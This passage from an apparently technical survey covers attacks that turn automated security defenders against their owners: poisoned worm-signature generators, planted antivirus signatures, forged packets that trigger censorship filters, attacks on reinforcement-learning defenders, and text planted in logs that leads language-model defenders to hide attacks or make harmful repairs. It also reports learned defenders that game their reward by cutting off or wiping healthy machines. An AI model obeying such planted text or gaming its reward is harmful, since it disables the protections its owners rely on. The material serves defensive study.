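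Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph, which looks for the few fragments that every copy of a disguised worm must contain. The software was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of its samples were irrelevant. Perdisci and colleagues found that an attacker who designed the irrelevant samples could defeat it with 50%, or one decoy for each copy of the worm.

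Each decoy shared random filler with its own copy of the worm but lacked the bytes needed to break in. Polygraph groups similar samples before it looks for common fragments, so it tended to pair each copy with its decoy instead of with other copies. The resulting signature omitted the bytes needed to break in.

Polygraph could also write a signature that adds up points for suspicious fragments, like the linear classifiers that Lowd and Meek studied. To spoil such a signature, the decoys carried overlapping pieces of phrases found in 5% to 20% of normal web requests. A normal request that contained the whole phrase then scored points for every piece and could outscore the worm. In one test with ten worms and ten decoys, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of harmless requests, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

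The table shows how often the attack succeeded in two series of runs, one of 45 and one of 20, which used different phrases. The attack succeeded if the signature failed to match the worm or, for the points system, flagged more than 1% of harmless requests.

| Type of signature | One decoy per worm | Two decoys per worm |
|---|---|---|
| All fragments, in any order | 73% and 65% | 89% and 95% |
| All fragments, in a fixed order | 60% and 40% | 73% and 90% |
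| Points for each fragment | 100% and 90% | 100% and 100% |
| All three types spoiled in the same run | 44% and 20% | 62% and 85% |

This attacker needed no feedback from the defender but had to know what normal traffic looked like. Perdisci and colleagues picked their phrases from 5,000 requests recorded on the network that also supplied their test traffic. They argue that such phrases are common everywhere, which is plausible for text that popular browsers add to each request. An outsider would still have to collect a sample elsewhere and hope it resembled the target's traffic. Perdisci and colleagues suggest two fixes, filtering out samples that contain such phrases and counting each byte towards only one fragment, but test neither.

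Newsome, Karp and Song, who designed Polygraph, found a deeper problem the same year. Their paper *Paragraph* assumes that every sample labelled as an attack really is one, so there are no decoys to filter out. Even then, the attacker writes the attacks and can fill them with misleading content.

In one version, every copy of the worm carries 400 unnecessary fragments, and the generator includes them all in its signature. The worm then leaves one out and no longer matches. When a corrected signature appears, the worm leaves out another. Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with 1,000 monitored addresses supplying samples. A correct signature stopped an ordinary worm after 4,990 infections. The worm that dropped fragments infected 330,000 computers, even though they assumed that each new signature reached every defender instantly.

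Another version can make the defender block legitimate users. The attacker picks a group of features that tend to occur together in a small share of normal requests, and puts a few of them in each attack. Suppose there are ten such features, each found in a fraction q of normal requests, and every attack carries three of the ten at random. Polygraph gives each feature a weight of 0.3/q, its frequency in attacks divided by its frequency in normal traffic, and multiplies the weights together. A normal request with all ten scores (0.3/q)^10. An attack scores (0.3/q)^3, multiplied by 1/w for the bytes that make it work, where w is how often those bytes appear in normal traffic. The normal request therefore scores at least as high as the attack when

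(0.3/q)^7 ≥ 1/w

If w is one in 10,000, this holds for any q up to about 8%, so the attacker can guess the frequency of the features quite badly and still succeed. The kind of harm depends on the maximum false positive rate that Polygraph's owner sets. If the affected requests exceed that maximum, Polygraph lets the attacks through; otherwise, it blocks those requests, which the attacker has chosen. Newsome and colleagues supported this version with mathematics but did not run it against a working network.

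Hamsa, a newer generator than Polygraph, stops adding fragments once a signature causes few enough false positives. Against a worm that included each of 400 useless fragments at random, Hamsa missed 5% of attacks after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%. Hamsa's simpler signature gave the attacker less to manipulate. This comparison concerns evasion and does not show that Hamsa would have blocked fewer legitimate requests.

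Newsome and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had yet deployed these generators widely, so the experiments never measured the risk to working organisations. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a device at the edge of a network can't compare the contents of requests unless its owner decrypts them there.

### Antivirus signatures in harmless files

In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) examined antivirus software that was already on millions of computers. Their attacker learns an existing signature and places matching bytes in data that the owner wants to keep, without influencing how the vendor writes signatures.

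Learning the signature is a form of probing. Wressnegger and colleagues altered part of a known malware file and scanned it again. If the alarm stopped, the signature depended on the altered part. They began with large sections, subdivided only the relevant ones, and then compared the results from several files of the same malware family. They don't report how many scans this took, but if the method halves a section each time, finding one isolated byte in a million-byte file takes about 40 scans. They ran all the scans on their own computers.

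They applied the method to 9,969 malware files, using the open-source scanner ClamAV and four unnamed commercial scanners. ClamAV's signatures are public, so they could check their results against the originals. About half were almost perfect, and three quarters differed from the original by no more than 4%.

On average across the five scanners, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns. Another 54% were checksums of a whole file or a large part of one, which are poorly suited to this attack because changing a single byte breaks the match. The method failed on the remaining 8%.

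The researchers then inserted the byte patterns into unrelated, harmless programs. On average, 68% of the patterns set off the scanner, but the rate ranged from 95% for ClamAV to 23% for one commercial product, which seemed to check whether the surrounding code made sense as malware. The difference is evidence that context checks help, although the researchers inferred the check from the results and could not switch it on and off.

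To harm a real user, an attacker must get the pattern into a valuable file without having access to that file. Wressnegger and colleagues showed three ways to do this. Text from a failed login ended up in a system log, and ClamAV, if set to delete or quarantine infected files, would remove the log, including its record of an attack on passwords. A single email could cause a commercial scanner to quarantine or delete a user's whole mailbox. A visit to a prepared website caused another scanner to block the browser's cookie store, which logged the user out of web applications. In each case, a program stored text from strangers in the same file as the owner's data, and the scanner acted on the whole file.

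Buying from several vendors can make this worse. Only 5.2% of the signatures overlapped fully with one from another vendor. A mail gateway from one company would therefore usually pass a message that sets off another company's scanner on the recipient's laptop. Using the same signatures in both places would stop the message at the gateway, but would give up the main advantage of a second vendor, the chance of catching malware the first one misses.

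The paper proposes other protections without testing them, including encrypting stored data, tying signatures to particular file types and exempting some files from quarantine. It also recommends storing material from different senders in separate files, citing Microsoft's Edge browser, which kept cookies that way. This design limited the damage from the attack, but Edge lost that benefit when Microsoft rebuilt it, for other reasons, on the same code as Google Chrome, which keeps cookies in one database.

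Wressnegger and colleagues mention a similar incident that had already happened outside the laboratory. In 2014, the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of transactions that many users store on their computers, contained the signature of an old virus. Microsoft's antivirus software identified the blockchain file as malware and removed it. Nobody has established whether this was an attack, an experiment or a prank.

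### Forged packets and national filters

Ptacek and Newsham's warning that forged packets could make a defender cut off innocent parties was based on logic. In 2021, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the idea on working national internet filters in *Your Censor is My Censor*. These filters are built for censorship rather than protection against intruders, but they block traffic in much the same way as a firewall. When some of them detect a forbidden word or website, they break the connection and then stop the two computers from communicating for a minute or more, even if everything they send afterwards is harmless.

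The researchers first had to learn the filters' rules, so they sent a forbidden request from machines they had obtained in China, Iran and Kazakhstan, followed by a series of harmless ones, and recorded which got through. This showed how long each block lasted, which ports it covered and whether new traffic restarted the timer. None of the filters required a complete handshake before imposing a block, so an attacker who could not see any replies could still trigger a block.

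They then launched the attack against their own computers, using a University of Washington service that sends forged packets only to machines whose operators have agreed to receive them. The forged packets made it appear that one of their computers had sent a forbidden request to another. They repeated each test 20 times.

| Filter | Length of block | Forged packets needed to sustain it | Result |
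|---|---|---|---|
| China, unencrypted web requests | 90 seconds | About four every three minutes | From no successes to complete success, depending on location |
| Kazakhstan | 120 seconds | 1,093 per second | Always worked with encrypted web requests; with unencrypted ones, worked from 8 of 16 locations |
| Iran | 180 seconds | 729 per second | Always worked |

The packet counts differ so much because some filters block more narrowly than others. China's block on unencrypted requests covers everything one computer sends to a particular service on another. The Iranian and Kazakh filters also match the sender's port number, which usually changes with each connection. The attacker can't predict that number and has to cover all 65,535 possibilities. Sending two packets for each port every 120 seconds takes 2 × 65,535 / 120, or 1,093 packets per second. The Kazakh attack still needs only about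 0.6 megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection can supply.

In Iran and Kazakhstan, any matching packet restarted the block's timer, so a victim's computer that kept trying to reconnect also prolonged its own outage. A firewall with the same rule would have the same fault, which its owner could avoid by letting blocks expire on schedule.

In Kazakhstan, whenever the attack failed, the forged packets and the victim's packets had taken routes that met only after passing the filter. The researchers suspect the two streams went through different filtering machines that didn't share their block lists. Such load sharing may also explain why, from one location in China, a single trigger blocked only about half of the later requests. Repeating the trigger improved the rate until about the seventh attempt. The filter's operators probably didn't intend this randomness as a protection,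 and it is a small obstacle to an attacker, who needs about seven attempts instead of one.

The attack also needs an internet provider that lets packets with false return addresses leave its network. The providers of the researchers' own machines blocked such packets, so the researchers had to use the special service. Blocking these packets is a long-standing precaution that works well where providers adopt it, but the victim can't make the attacker's provider adopt it.

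Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, summarises the paper's suggested remedies, which have no test results. Before dropping traffic, a filter could check that the sequence numbers in a packet fit a real connection, or show a notice instead of silently discarding packets. A victim could switch to another address, though the attacker might block that one too.

There is better evidence for a different check, a simple test of whether a claim is true before acting on it. Bock and colleagues recount how, in 2014, the developers of VPN Gate, a service for evading censorship, noticed that China's filter was copying their published server list and blocking every address on it. They added innocent addresses to the list, and the filter blocked those as well. The trick worked for two days, until the filter began to verify that an address belonged to a VPN server before blocking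 it.

### How much probing the attacks needed

The attackers in these experiments needed very different amounts of knowledge about the defender. Chung and Mok's attackers sent their fragments without looking for a response and tried several lengths because they did not know Autograph's settings. The worm that drops one fragment at a time has to detect when a new signature is in force, which it can do by checking whether its attacks still get through. Newsome and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to detect this quickly, because dropping a fragment late does it little harm.

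Wressnegger and colleagues needed thousands of verdicts but could get them privately from software anyone can install. Bock and colleagues had to probe live systems and needed computers on both sides of the filter. They tested all 65,535 ports and spread some measurements over 24 hours. To do this to a company, an attacker would first need a machine inside its network.

Automata learning is a more general family of probing techniques. It uses yes-or-no answers to reconstruct regular expressions, a compact notation for sets of strings. Antivirus byte patterns are a simple kind of regular expression. A learning program builds a candidate rule from the answers so far, looks for an input on which the candidate and the real filter disagree, and revises the candidate. It can recover rules that altering and rescanning misses, such as two alternative patterns in the same file. Finding the disagreements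 can take many queries, however, so the technique works best on an offline copy of the product.

Organisations that run hidden sensors may publish summaries of the attacks they record, for example by port number and hour. In a probe-response attack, an attacker uses these summaries to find the sensors. The attacker sends distinctive traffic to a range of addresses and checks whether it shows up in the next summary. If it does, the range contains a sensor, and the attacker halves the range and tries again. Finding one sensor among 65,536 addresses takes 16 rounds and roughly 65,000 packets. The attacker can then avoid the sensor or fill it with forged input. Publishing less detail, or publishing it later, slows the search but makes the summaries less useful to defenders.

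### What carries over to current defenders

Some of these results depended on details that are now only of historical interest, such as how Autograph cut traffic into blocks and which phrases confused Polygraph. The commercial scanners that Wressnegger and colleagues tested have had years of updates, so their 68% average is a poor guide to any product sold now. The filter results are limited in the same way, because operators can change the filters without notice.

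In the experiment, Autograph judged samples suspicious by their sender's behaviour but then blocked future traffic by its content. Any defender that automatically gathers samples and writes rules from what they have in common can make the same mistake, whether it uses string matching or a modern machine-learning model. The mistake doesn't depend on worms or unencrypted traffic. Chung and Mok's comparison with Vigilante suggests a remedy, which is to require evidence that the matched feature contributes to an attack. The comparison rests only on Vigilante's design, since they did not attack Vigilante in practice.

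The ease of private probing has probably changed more. An attacker can privately test any number of files against a scanner that keeps its signatures on the customer's computer. When a scanner instead sends files to the vendor for a verdict, the vendor can notice a long series of nearly identical files and refuse to give one. Many products now combine the two methods, so an attacker may still learn the local part of the rules in private.

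Bock, Alaraj and colleagues studied a different attack, in which filtering devices flood a victim with traffic, and concluded that firewalls and intrusion prevention systems in countries without censorship are also vulnerable. Their finding does not show that a company's firewall can be made to block traffic between two innocent computers. An owner can find out by checking whether the firewall verifies the handshake before it blocks, how much each block covers and what restarts the block's timer.

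None of the experiments included a security team that might have noticed and intervened, so they can't show how long an outage would last in practice, though the designs give some indication. The national filters' blocks usually expired within three minutes unless renewed, whereas a bad signature from Autograph would have stayed in force until somebody found and removed it. An owner who lets software write its own rules could limit that damage by putting an expiry date on each new rule, but the software would then have to detect a persistent attacker again each time the rule lapsed.

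## Experiments on reinforcement-learning defenders in simulated networks

The signature generators and filters in the earlier experiments followed rules written by people. A reinforcement-learning defender learns its own policy, so an attacker might corrupt its training or practise against the trained defender to find its weaknesses. Researchers have tried both in simulators, and the defenders usually performed much worse. It is harder to tell whether the defenders damaged their own networks or just failed to stop the intruder.

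### How a defender learns

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained defenders for a test network of 32 nodes (connected devices) and 48 links. At each step, the defender receives a list of 80 ones and zeros that records whether each node is compromised and whether each link is on. It then picks one of 68 actions. It can isolate and patch any node, reconnect any node, move the critical server in one of three ways, or do nothing.

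After each action, the training program gives the defender a reward. This is a number that goes up when the critical server is safe and many nodes can reach it, and down when the intruder takes more nodes or the defender has to move the server. The defender learns to maximise the total of its future rewards. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of that total for taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

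r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network stores the estimates because even this small simulated network has 2^80 possible states.

The defender optimizes for whatever the reward measures, so the defender in the example from CSET and the Turing Institute could succeed by switching every system off. In *SoK*, a review of research in this field, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a defender that locks every account.

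The usual remedy is to subtract something for disruption. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, used this reward at step t:

r = 1 − αβ^t(U/N) − β^t(C × c) − m

U is the number of nodes that cannot reach the critical server, out of N in total. C is the number of newly compromised nodes, and c is the penalty for each. The last term, m, is a penalty that applies only when the defender moves the server. The constants α and β are at least 1, and a β above 1 increases the penalty for delay. If the intruder takes the critical server, or the defender attempts an impossible action, the reward is −1.

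Suppose that α and β are both 1 and the network has 100 nodes. Cutting off one harmless node then lowers the reward by 0.01 per step. Cutting off all of them lowers it to about 0, which is still better than the −1 for losing the server. If the defender would probably lose the server otherwise, disconnecting every node therefore earns more reward under this formula. A larger α would discourage this. The choice of α and β sets the penalty for a wrong block, C in the earlier formula for when to act, and so affects what the defender learns.

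The simulator built for CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition for automated defenders, deducts one point whenever a defender orders a Restore. A Restore wipes a machine and rebuilds it from a clean copy.

### False readings during training

Han and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the defender would keep learning after it moved from the simulator into service, which would let an attacker who could falsify its observations also poison its training.

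In the first experiments, the attacker could reverse the sign of a small share of the defender's rewards, such as 5%, and chose the ones that would increase the defender's errors most. This only delayed the defender in learning the best actions.

The researchers then falsified the readings of the network's state. At each step, the attacker could make one healthy node look compromised (a false positive) and one compromised node look healthy (a false negative). The attacker tried possible changes and kept those that most reduced the estimated value of the defender's best next action. The false state enters the Q-learning formula as the next state, s′, so the error also affects what the defender learns about the states that lead to it.

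The 2019 experiment used a weaker attacker. The network had 100 nodes and 172 links, and the attacker knew about only 34 nodes in one version and 51 in the other. It had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a substitute on the part of the network it could see and used that to choose which readings to falsify. When no readings were falsified, the defenders learned to isolate four nodes in the first version, which preserved 92 of the 100, and five in the second, which preserved 82.

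The attacker could falsify readings for only a short list of nodes, with four, six or eight available for false positives and two for false negatives. In the strongest attack, it knew 51 nodes, had the longest list and inserted two false readings of each kind per step. The intruder then captured the critical server in almost every trial. The attack worked on defenders trained by two methods, although the substitute model was trained by only one of them. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret does not protect the defender effectively, which agrees with Vorobeychik and Li's theoretical argument.

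But this attacker may have had more help than a real outsider would. The researchers made the short lists by first running the attack with no limit on which nodes it could falsify, then noting which ones it falsified most often. The lists differed between the two types of defender, which suggests that these first runs used the defenders themselves as well as the substitute.

The charts in the 2019 paper separate trials in which the critical server fell from trials in which the defender only preserved fewer nodes. This is more informative than a single score, but it does not show how much damage the defender did itself, because a node can be lost when the intruder takes it or when the defender cuts it off. Every attack also combined false positives with false negatives. Adding nodes to the false-positive list made the attack stronger, while going beyond two on the false-negative list made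 no obvious difference. False alarms may therefore have caused much of the damage, although a longer list also let the attacker corrupt more training steps.

The two kinds of loss can also be hard to separate in principle. This defender can isolate only one node per step. If a false alarm leads it to isolate a harmless node, it disrupts the network and also lets the attack through, because it has used the step in which it could have stopped the intruder.

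Han and colleagues also tested a countermeasure that tries to undo the attack. For each observation, the defender searches for the changes to the readings that would most increase the value of its best action, and learns from the corrected version. With this countermeasure, the server was compromised in less than 30% of trials on average, down from almost 100%. The countermeasure worked even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings, and it usually did little harm when there was no attack. However, it slowed training considerably because the defender had to check every node.

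### Attackers who must act through the network

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, objected to the assumption that attackers could edit a defender's observations directly. They argued that this would require tampering with network traffic and with the logs on individual machines, which ordinary measures such as encryption can prevent. An attacker able to do it would already be so powerful that they would have little reason to start by fooling the defender.

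FARLAND is a framework for designing simulated networks. Its developers thought an attacker would more plausibly influence the defender through real actions on machines it had already compromised, and they built FARLAND partly to study this. Its "deceptive" attacker decides what it wants the defender to observe, then predicts which actions on the compromised machines would produce those observations. It might imitate a known attack technique without pursuing the usual goal, or copy the behaviour of ordinary users. Its aim can be to make the defender perform worse in general or, to turn the defender against its owner more directly, to provoke a particular response.

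The objection is strong for data on its way to the defender but weaker for what a compromised machine reports about itself, because an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to falsify its logs before they are encrypted. It also affects the two kinds of false reading differently. An intruder can make a healthy machine look compromised by attacking it noisily from another machine, but has to stay quiet or alter the records to make a compromised machine look healthy.

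FARLAND also simulates ordinary users, who transfer files, send messages and run programs. Without them, a defender could learn to treat any activity as an attack. In the 2018 experiment, for example, the defender's detector caught 90% of compromises and raised no false alarms before the attack began. A defender trained on such readings has no reason to learn that alarms can be false, so it may be much easier to fool than one that encountered false alarms throughout training.

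### Trident: an attacker that practises

Most tests of reinforcement-learning defenders use a scripted attacker that never changes its approach. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, August 2026) instead uses an attacker that learns by practicing against a defender whose training is finished.

Trident uses three language models. One summarises the log of an earlier game, one plans a strategy, and one turns the plan into a program that directs a simulated intruder through a whole game. Software scores the resulting log, adding points for progress such as taking control of machines or disrupting services, and deducting points for failed or wasted actions. Training changes only the planner, which proposes strategies in groups of eight and becomes more likely to produce plans like those that scored above their group's average.

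The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender, starting from more than 13,000 recorded games. The defenders did not learn during the contest. Trident received only what an intruder could observe and lost points if its programs tried to read the simulator's hidden data. In effect, it probed an offline copy of each defender many times with no risk of discovery.

The experiments used two simulators. CAGE 4 represented a military network with two deployed sites, a headquarters, and a contractor's undefended network, where the intruder started. Five defending agents worked together for 500 steps, and the number of computers and their weaknesses changed from game to game. CyberWheel represented an office network with 15 computers and a single defender that could set up decoys, and its games lasted 100 steps.

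The table gives each defender's average return, meaning its average total reward per game. In CAGE 4, the defender loses points whenever something goes wrong, so a return close to zero is good.

| Defender | Return against the standard attacker | Return against Trident | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4: KEEP, which represents the network as a graph | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| CAGE 4: H-MARL, coordinated by expert-written rules | −133 | −850 | 541% |
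| CAGE 4: another version of H-MARL | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| CAGE 4: MARL, whose agents learn separately | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel's own defender | 4,575 | 36 | 99% |

The mean decline for the four CAGE 4 defenders is 628%, so on average they lost about seven times as many points as before. That average depends heavily on the defenders' original returns. Against Trident, the second version of H-MARL lost 1,301 more points and the first version only 717 more, but the first has the larger percentage decline because it began with a much better return. Comparing the four defenders' total losses instead gives an increase of 376%, which is still severe.

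Training accounted for much of Trident's success. Without it, the same planning model caused a mean decline of 183% in CAGE 4. A more conventional attacker, which learned by reinforcement to choose each step and used no language model, caused a decline of only 36%. In CyberWheel, however, the conventional attacker lowered the defender's return to −66, slightly further than Trident did. The CyberWheel defender was therefore vulnerable to adaptive attackers with or without a language model.

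Trident's programs show some of what it learned. In CyberWheel, one dropped a target after repeated failures suggested it was a decoy. In CAGE 4, another prioritized machines it already partly controlled, while the standard attacker treated all machines alike.

Neither tactic involves a forged alarm. Trident earned points for compromising machines and disrupting services, but none for tricking the defender into cutting off a healthy machine, so most of the extra loss probably came from attacks that the defenders failed to stop. The returns that Masukawa and colleagues report cannot confirm this, because they combine losses from attacks with losses from cutting off healthy machines.

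The CyberWheel defender gains points when the intruder attacks a decoy. An intruder that learns to avoid decoys can remove most of those points without doing more damage, so a 99% fall in the defender's return does not mean the network lost 99% of its protection.

### What a CAGE 4 score counts

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) is an audit that helps interpret Trident's results. A CAGE 4 defender loses points when simulated users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the intruder completes certain damaging actions. It also loses one point for each Restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's documentation.

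Against the standard attacker, KEEP ordered about 77 Restores per game and lost 187 points in all, so the charge for Restores made up 41% of its loss. For H-MARL, the figure was 27%. Most of the gap between the two defenders' scores came from the number of Restores they ordered.

Many of KEEP's Restores were also unnecessary. Only 45.6% of them hit a machine where the intruder was present just before the Restore finished, so KEEP wiped about 42 machines per game that had no intruder on them. This happened in normal operation, with nobody forging alarms, although the simulator's ordinary users do set off some false ones. It is the clearest measurement in these studies of a defender disrupting its own network.

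Rice and colleagues also built a more destructive attacker by hand, using the format of Trident's planner but no language model. Against it, KEEP's loss rose to 1,116 points, but the extra loss did not come from wiping more machines. KEEP ordered slightly fewer Restores, about 74, and the points charged for them fell to 6.6% of the loss.

A rough calculation limits the share of KEEP's losses against Trident that could have come from Restore penalties. A Restore takes five steps, so five agents that wait for each one to finish can complete at most 500 in a 500-step game. KEEP normally waits this way. If the copy that Trident faced did too, Restore penalties made up at most 500 of the 2,084 points it lost, or about 24%. If it ordered 74 Restores, as it did against the hand-built attacker, they made up less than 4%.

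Besides losing points for restoring machines, a defender can lose them by blocking traffic. When a user cannot reach a service, the penalty is the same whether the intruder or the defender caused it. CAGE 4 has a function meant to break the score down by machine, but it fails with an error when called. The published scores are not enough to work out fully how many points were lost to the intruder and how many to the defender's own actions.

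A defender's score can change even when nothing on the network does. If a defender orders a Restore while the agent responsible is still busy, the simulator discards the order but still deducts points for it. KEEP and H-MARL normally avoid this by checking whether an agent is free. Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check and replayed 100 games. The defender carried out the same actions in every game, but its average score fell from −136 to −282. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the defender had become far more disruptive.

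The audit also found that two runs of the same policy through the same 100 games differed by up to 15 points, because KEEP chooses its actions partly at random. That is enough to change the order of closely ranked defenders, but far too small to explain the 1,881-point decline that Trident caused.

Results also vary between training runs. Three attempts to train KEEP from scratch, using a repaired version of its released training program, ended with average scores of −190, −219 and −317. Masukawa and colleagues trained their own copy of KEEP, so the figure of −2,084 describes only that copy, and another might have held up better or worse. The other three defenders' performance also declined, so Trident's success against this copy is unlikely to be just luck.

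Randomness in KEEP's choice of actions unexpectedly improved its score. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score against the standard attacker fell from −187 to −552. That attacker does not study the defender's habits, so the improvement did not come from hiding a threshold from an attacker probing for it.

### From the simulator to a real network

McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security between 2018 and 2025, and looked for 11 common faults in method. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. About 41% tested their systems in environments that were at least partly oversimplified. More than half did not fully account for changing conditions, most often because they assumed that other participants, such as attackers, would always behave the same way. Only seven of the papers were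 about automated network defence, and the review excluded systems with several cooperating agents, like those in CAGE 4. Its percentages are therefore a reason for caution about the wider field, but only weak evidence about the particular defenders that Trident faced.

The review's own experiments are more direct evidence. They used a simulated network of 13 computers and two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the critical server and one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against the direct attacker scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against the second. Some of that fall happened because the second attacker is harder to stop, since even a defender trained against it scored only −61.0. The remaining 43 points, about half the fall, are a better estimate of how much the first defender lost by facing an unfamiliar attacker.

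Training against both attackers improved the defender's score against the second attacker to −79.2, about 25 points better than that of the defender trained without it. However, its score against the direct attacker fell from −19.0 to −40.2.

A much smaller change, reversing the order of moves, had a similar effect. In this simulator, the attacker and the defender take turns. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when it moved second. Intruders on a real network do not take turns with the defender, so a policy that depends on the order of moves could fail even against an attack it has encountered many times.

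These results make it likely that a reinforcement-learning defender would also struggle with unfamiliar attackers on a real network, but they do not show how much. Simulators make some things easier for the attacker, who gets unlimited practice against a defender that never changes and has no staff to step in. An intruder facing a privately trained defender might get only a few attempts, and Han and colleagues found that their attack was generally weaker when the attacker could see less of the network. Simulators also make some things easier for the defender, which reads a list of ones and zeros instead of much messier real telemetry and faces an attacker limited to a short list of actions.

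Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, so there is no experience from working networks to settle the question.

Researchers could still use a simulator to study the narrower question of how much damage an attacker can make a defender do to its own network. They could add an intruder that provokes alarms but never compromises another machine or disrupts a service, then compare the defender's containment actions and users' lost work with those in games where the intruder stays idle. The defender would have caused any extra disruption. FARLAND's deceptive attacker would suit this test, and the step-by-step records that Rice and colleagues added to CAGE 4 would let researchers count the healthy machines the defender wiped.

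## Experiments on language-model defenders that read logs

A language-model defender reads the text of log entries, whereas the reinforcement-learning defenders in the simulators read lists of numbers. Molina-Markham and colleagues objected that only a powerful attacker could edit a defender's observations. That objection is much weaker here, because an attacker may be able to get text into the log just by sending a request that fails.

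In experiments from 2025 and 2026, carefully written text hid attacks from language models and led them to propose or run harmful changes. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions mostly failed.

### Why logs are a special case

Indirect prompt injection usually requires the attacker to put text somewhere, such as a web page or an email, and wait for a model to retrieve it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that logs make this easier. Organisations record incoming traffic by design, so the attacker's text reaches the logs without extra effort. The attack and the planted text can also arrive in one request, so that the log entry containing evidence of the attack also contains the text meant to explain it away.

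An attacker can plant text in a log even when the system blocks the request. Suppose someone tries to log in under an invented name, and the system refuses but records the name. A model that reads the log will then read whatever the attacker typed. Errors are particularly useful to an attacker because software tends to record them in detail. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that error messages typically include the input that caused them, so any ordinary user of an application may be able to plant text.

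Investigators need to know exactly what the attacker sent, so an owner can't fix this by keeping less accurate logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions with decoys, recommends that designers assume attackers can write text that appears word for word in telemetry.

The experiments below measure either how well planted text hides an attack or how often it provokes a harmful action. A model that is easily fooled in one way may not be in the other, so the two kinds of success rate are not interchangeable.

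### Hiding an attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested only whether planted text could hide an attack. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the analyst and gave it no tools and no power to change anything. Its three tasks were to classify log entries, summarise them and recommend responses. For each task, the researchers used software to write 200 entries, 120 describing attacks and 80 harmless, then planted text in the 120 attack entries.

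The experiments used four styles of text. The first was a blunt order to the model to disregard its instructions. The second falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator. The third imitated the end of the log, followed by an official verdict. The fourth was an instruction disguised as encoded data. Each style was tested on each of three tasks at four levels of protection, for a total of 48 conditions.

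The blunt orders never got a model to classify an attack as harmless, and they spoiled at most 15% of summaries. The fake encoded text failed in all 12 of its conditions. The table shows how often the other two styles succeeded.

| Task and style of planted text | No protection | Outsiders' text marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with only fixed answers allowed |
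|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The model could recognise the attacks when the fake encoded text failed to influence it, so the 68% and 96% can't be explained by attacks that were too hard to spot.

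The criteria for success differed by task. For classification, the model had to call the attack harmless. For recommendations, it had to advise doing nothing or discourage staff from escalating. For summaries, it had to accept the planted instruction, leave out the attack or reach a harmless verdict that the entry contradicted. According to the paper's scoring, none of the unprotected summaries spoiled by forged structure explicitly labelled the attack harmless. They left it out or played it down, so a check for harmless labels would have missed them. However, the paper's example of a spoiled summary calls the entry benign, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

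The protections helped less than an owner might expect. Limiting the model to fixed answers raised the success rate of false claims of authority in classification from 15% to 33%. The margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang observe that the limit applies only after the model has read the false claim. This explains why the limit might not help, but it doesn't explain why it raised the attack's success rate.

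Averaged over all tasks and styles, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed answers. But half of the styles hardly worked even without protection. With fixed answers, an attacker who chose the best style for each task would still have succeeded 33% of the time in classification, 38% in summaries and 20% in recommendations.

The 96% is also much higher than the rate in Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, where a similar attack on a log summariser succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models and nine conditions. The two experiments used different models and different planted text, so the gap mainly shows how much the result depends on those choices.

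### Steering an agent into harming its own system

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These agents are not security products, but they follow the same loop as an automated defender. An alert triggers the agent, which then proposes or carries out a repair.

The attacker in this study knew nothing about the agent and had no access beyond the application's public pages. The attacker first searched for the application's entry points and the software it ran on, then sent many faulty requests containing the planted text, hoping the application would record some of them as errors. In one run, 120 requests produced 29 log entries containing the text. The burst of errors also triggered the agent, because the test system raised an alert after more than 100 web errors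 in a minute.

The text offered the agent a false explanation for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system, but gave it no orders. The agent had to find a cause and a remedy, and the log appeared to contain both. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", because the attacker supplies an easy but wrong way for the agent to complete its task.

The researchers tested the attack on three applications from a standard research test bench: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash adds supervision of the agent's workflow and lessons from past failures. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent install software from the attacker's source, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The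 researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, design, model and goal five times.

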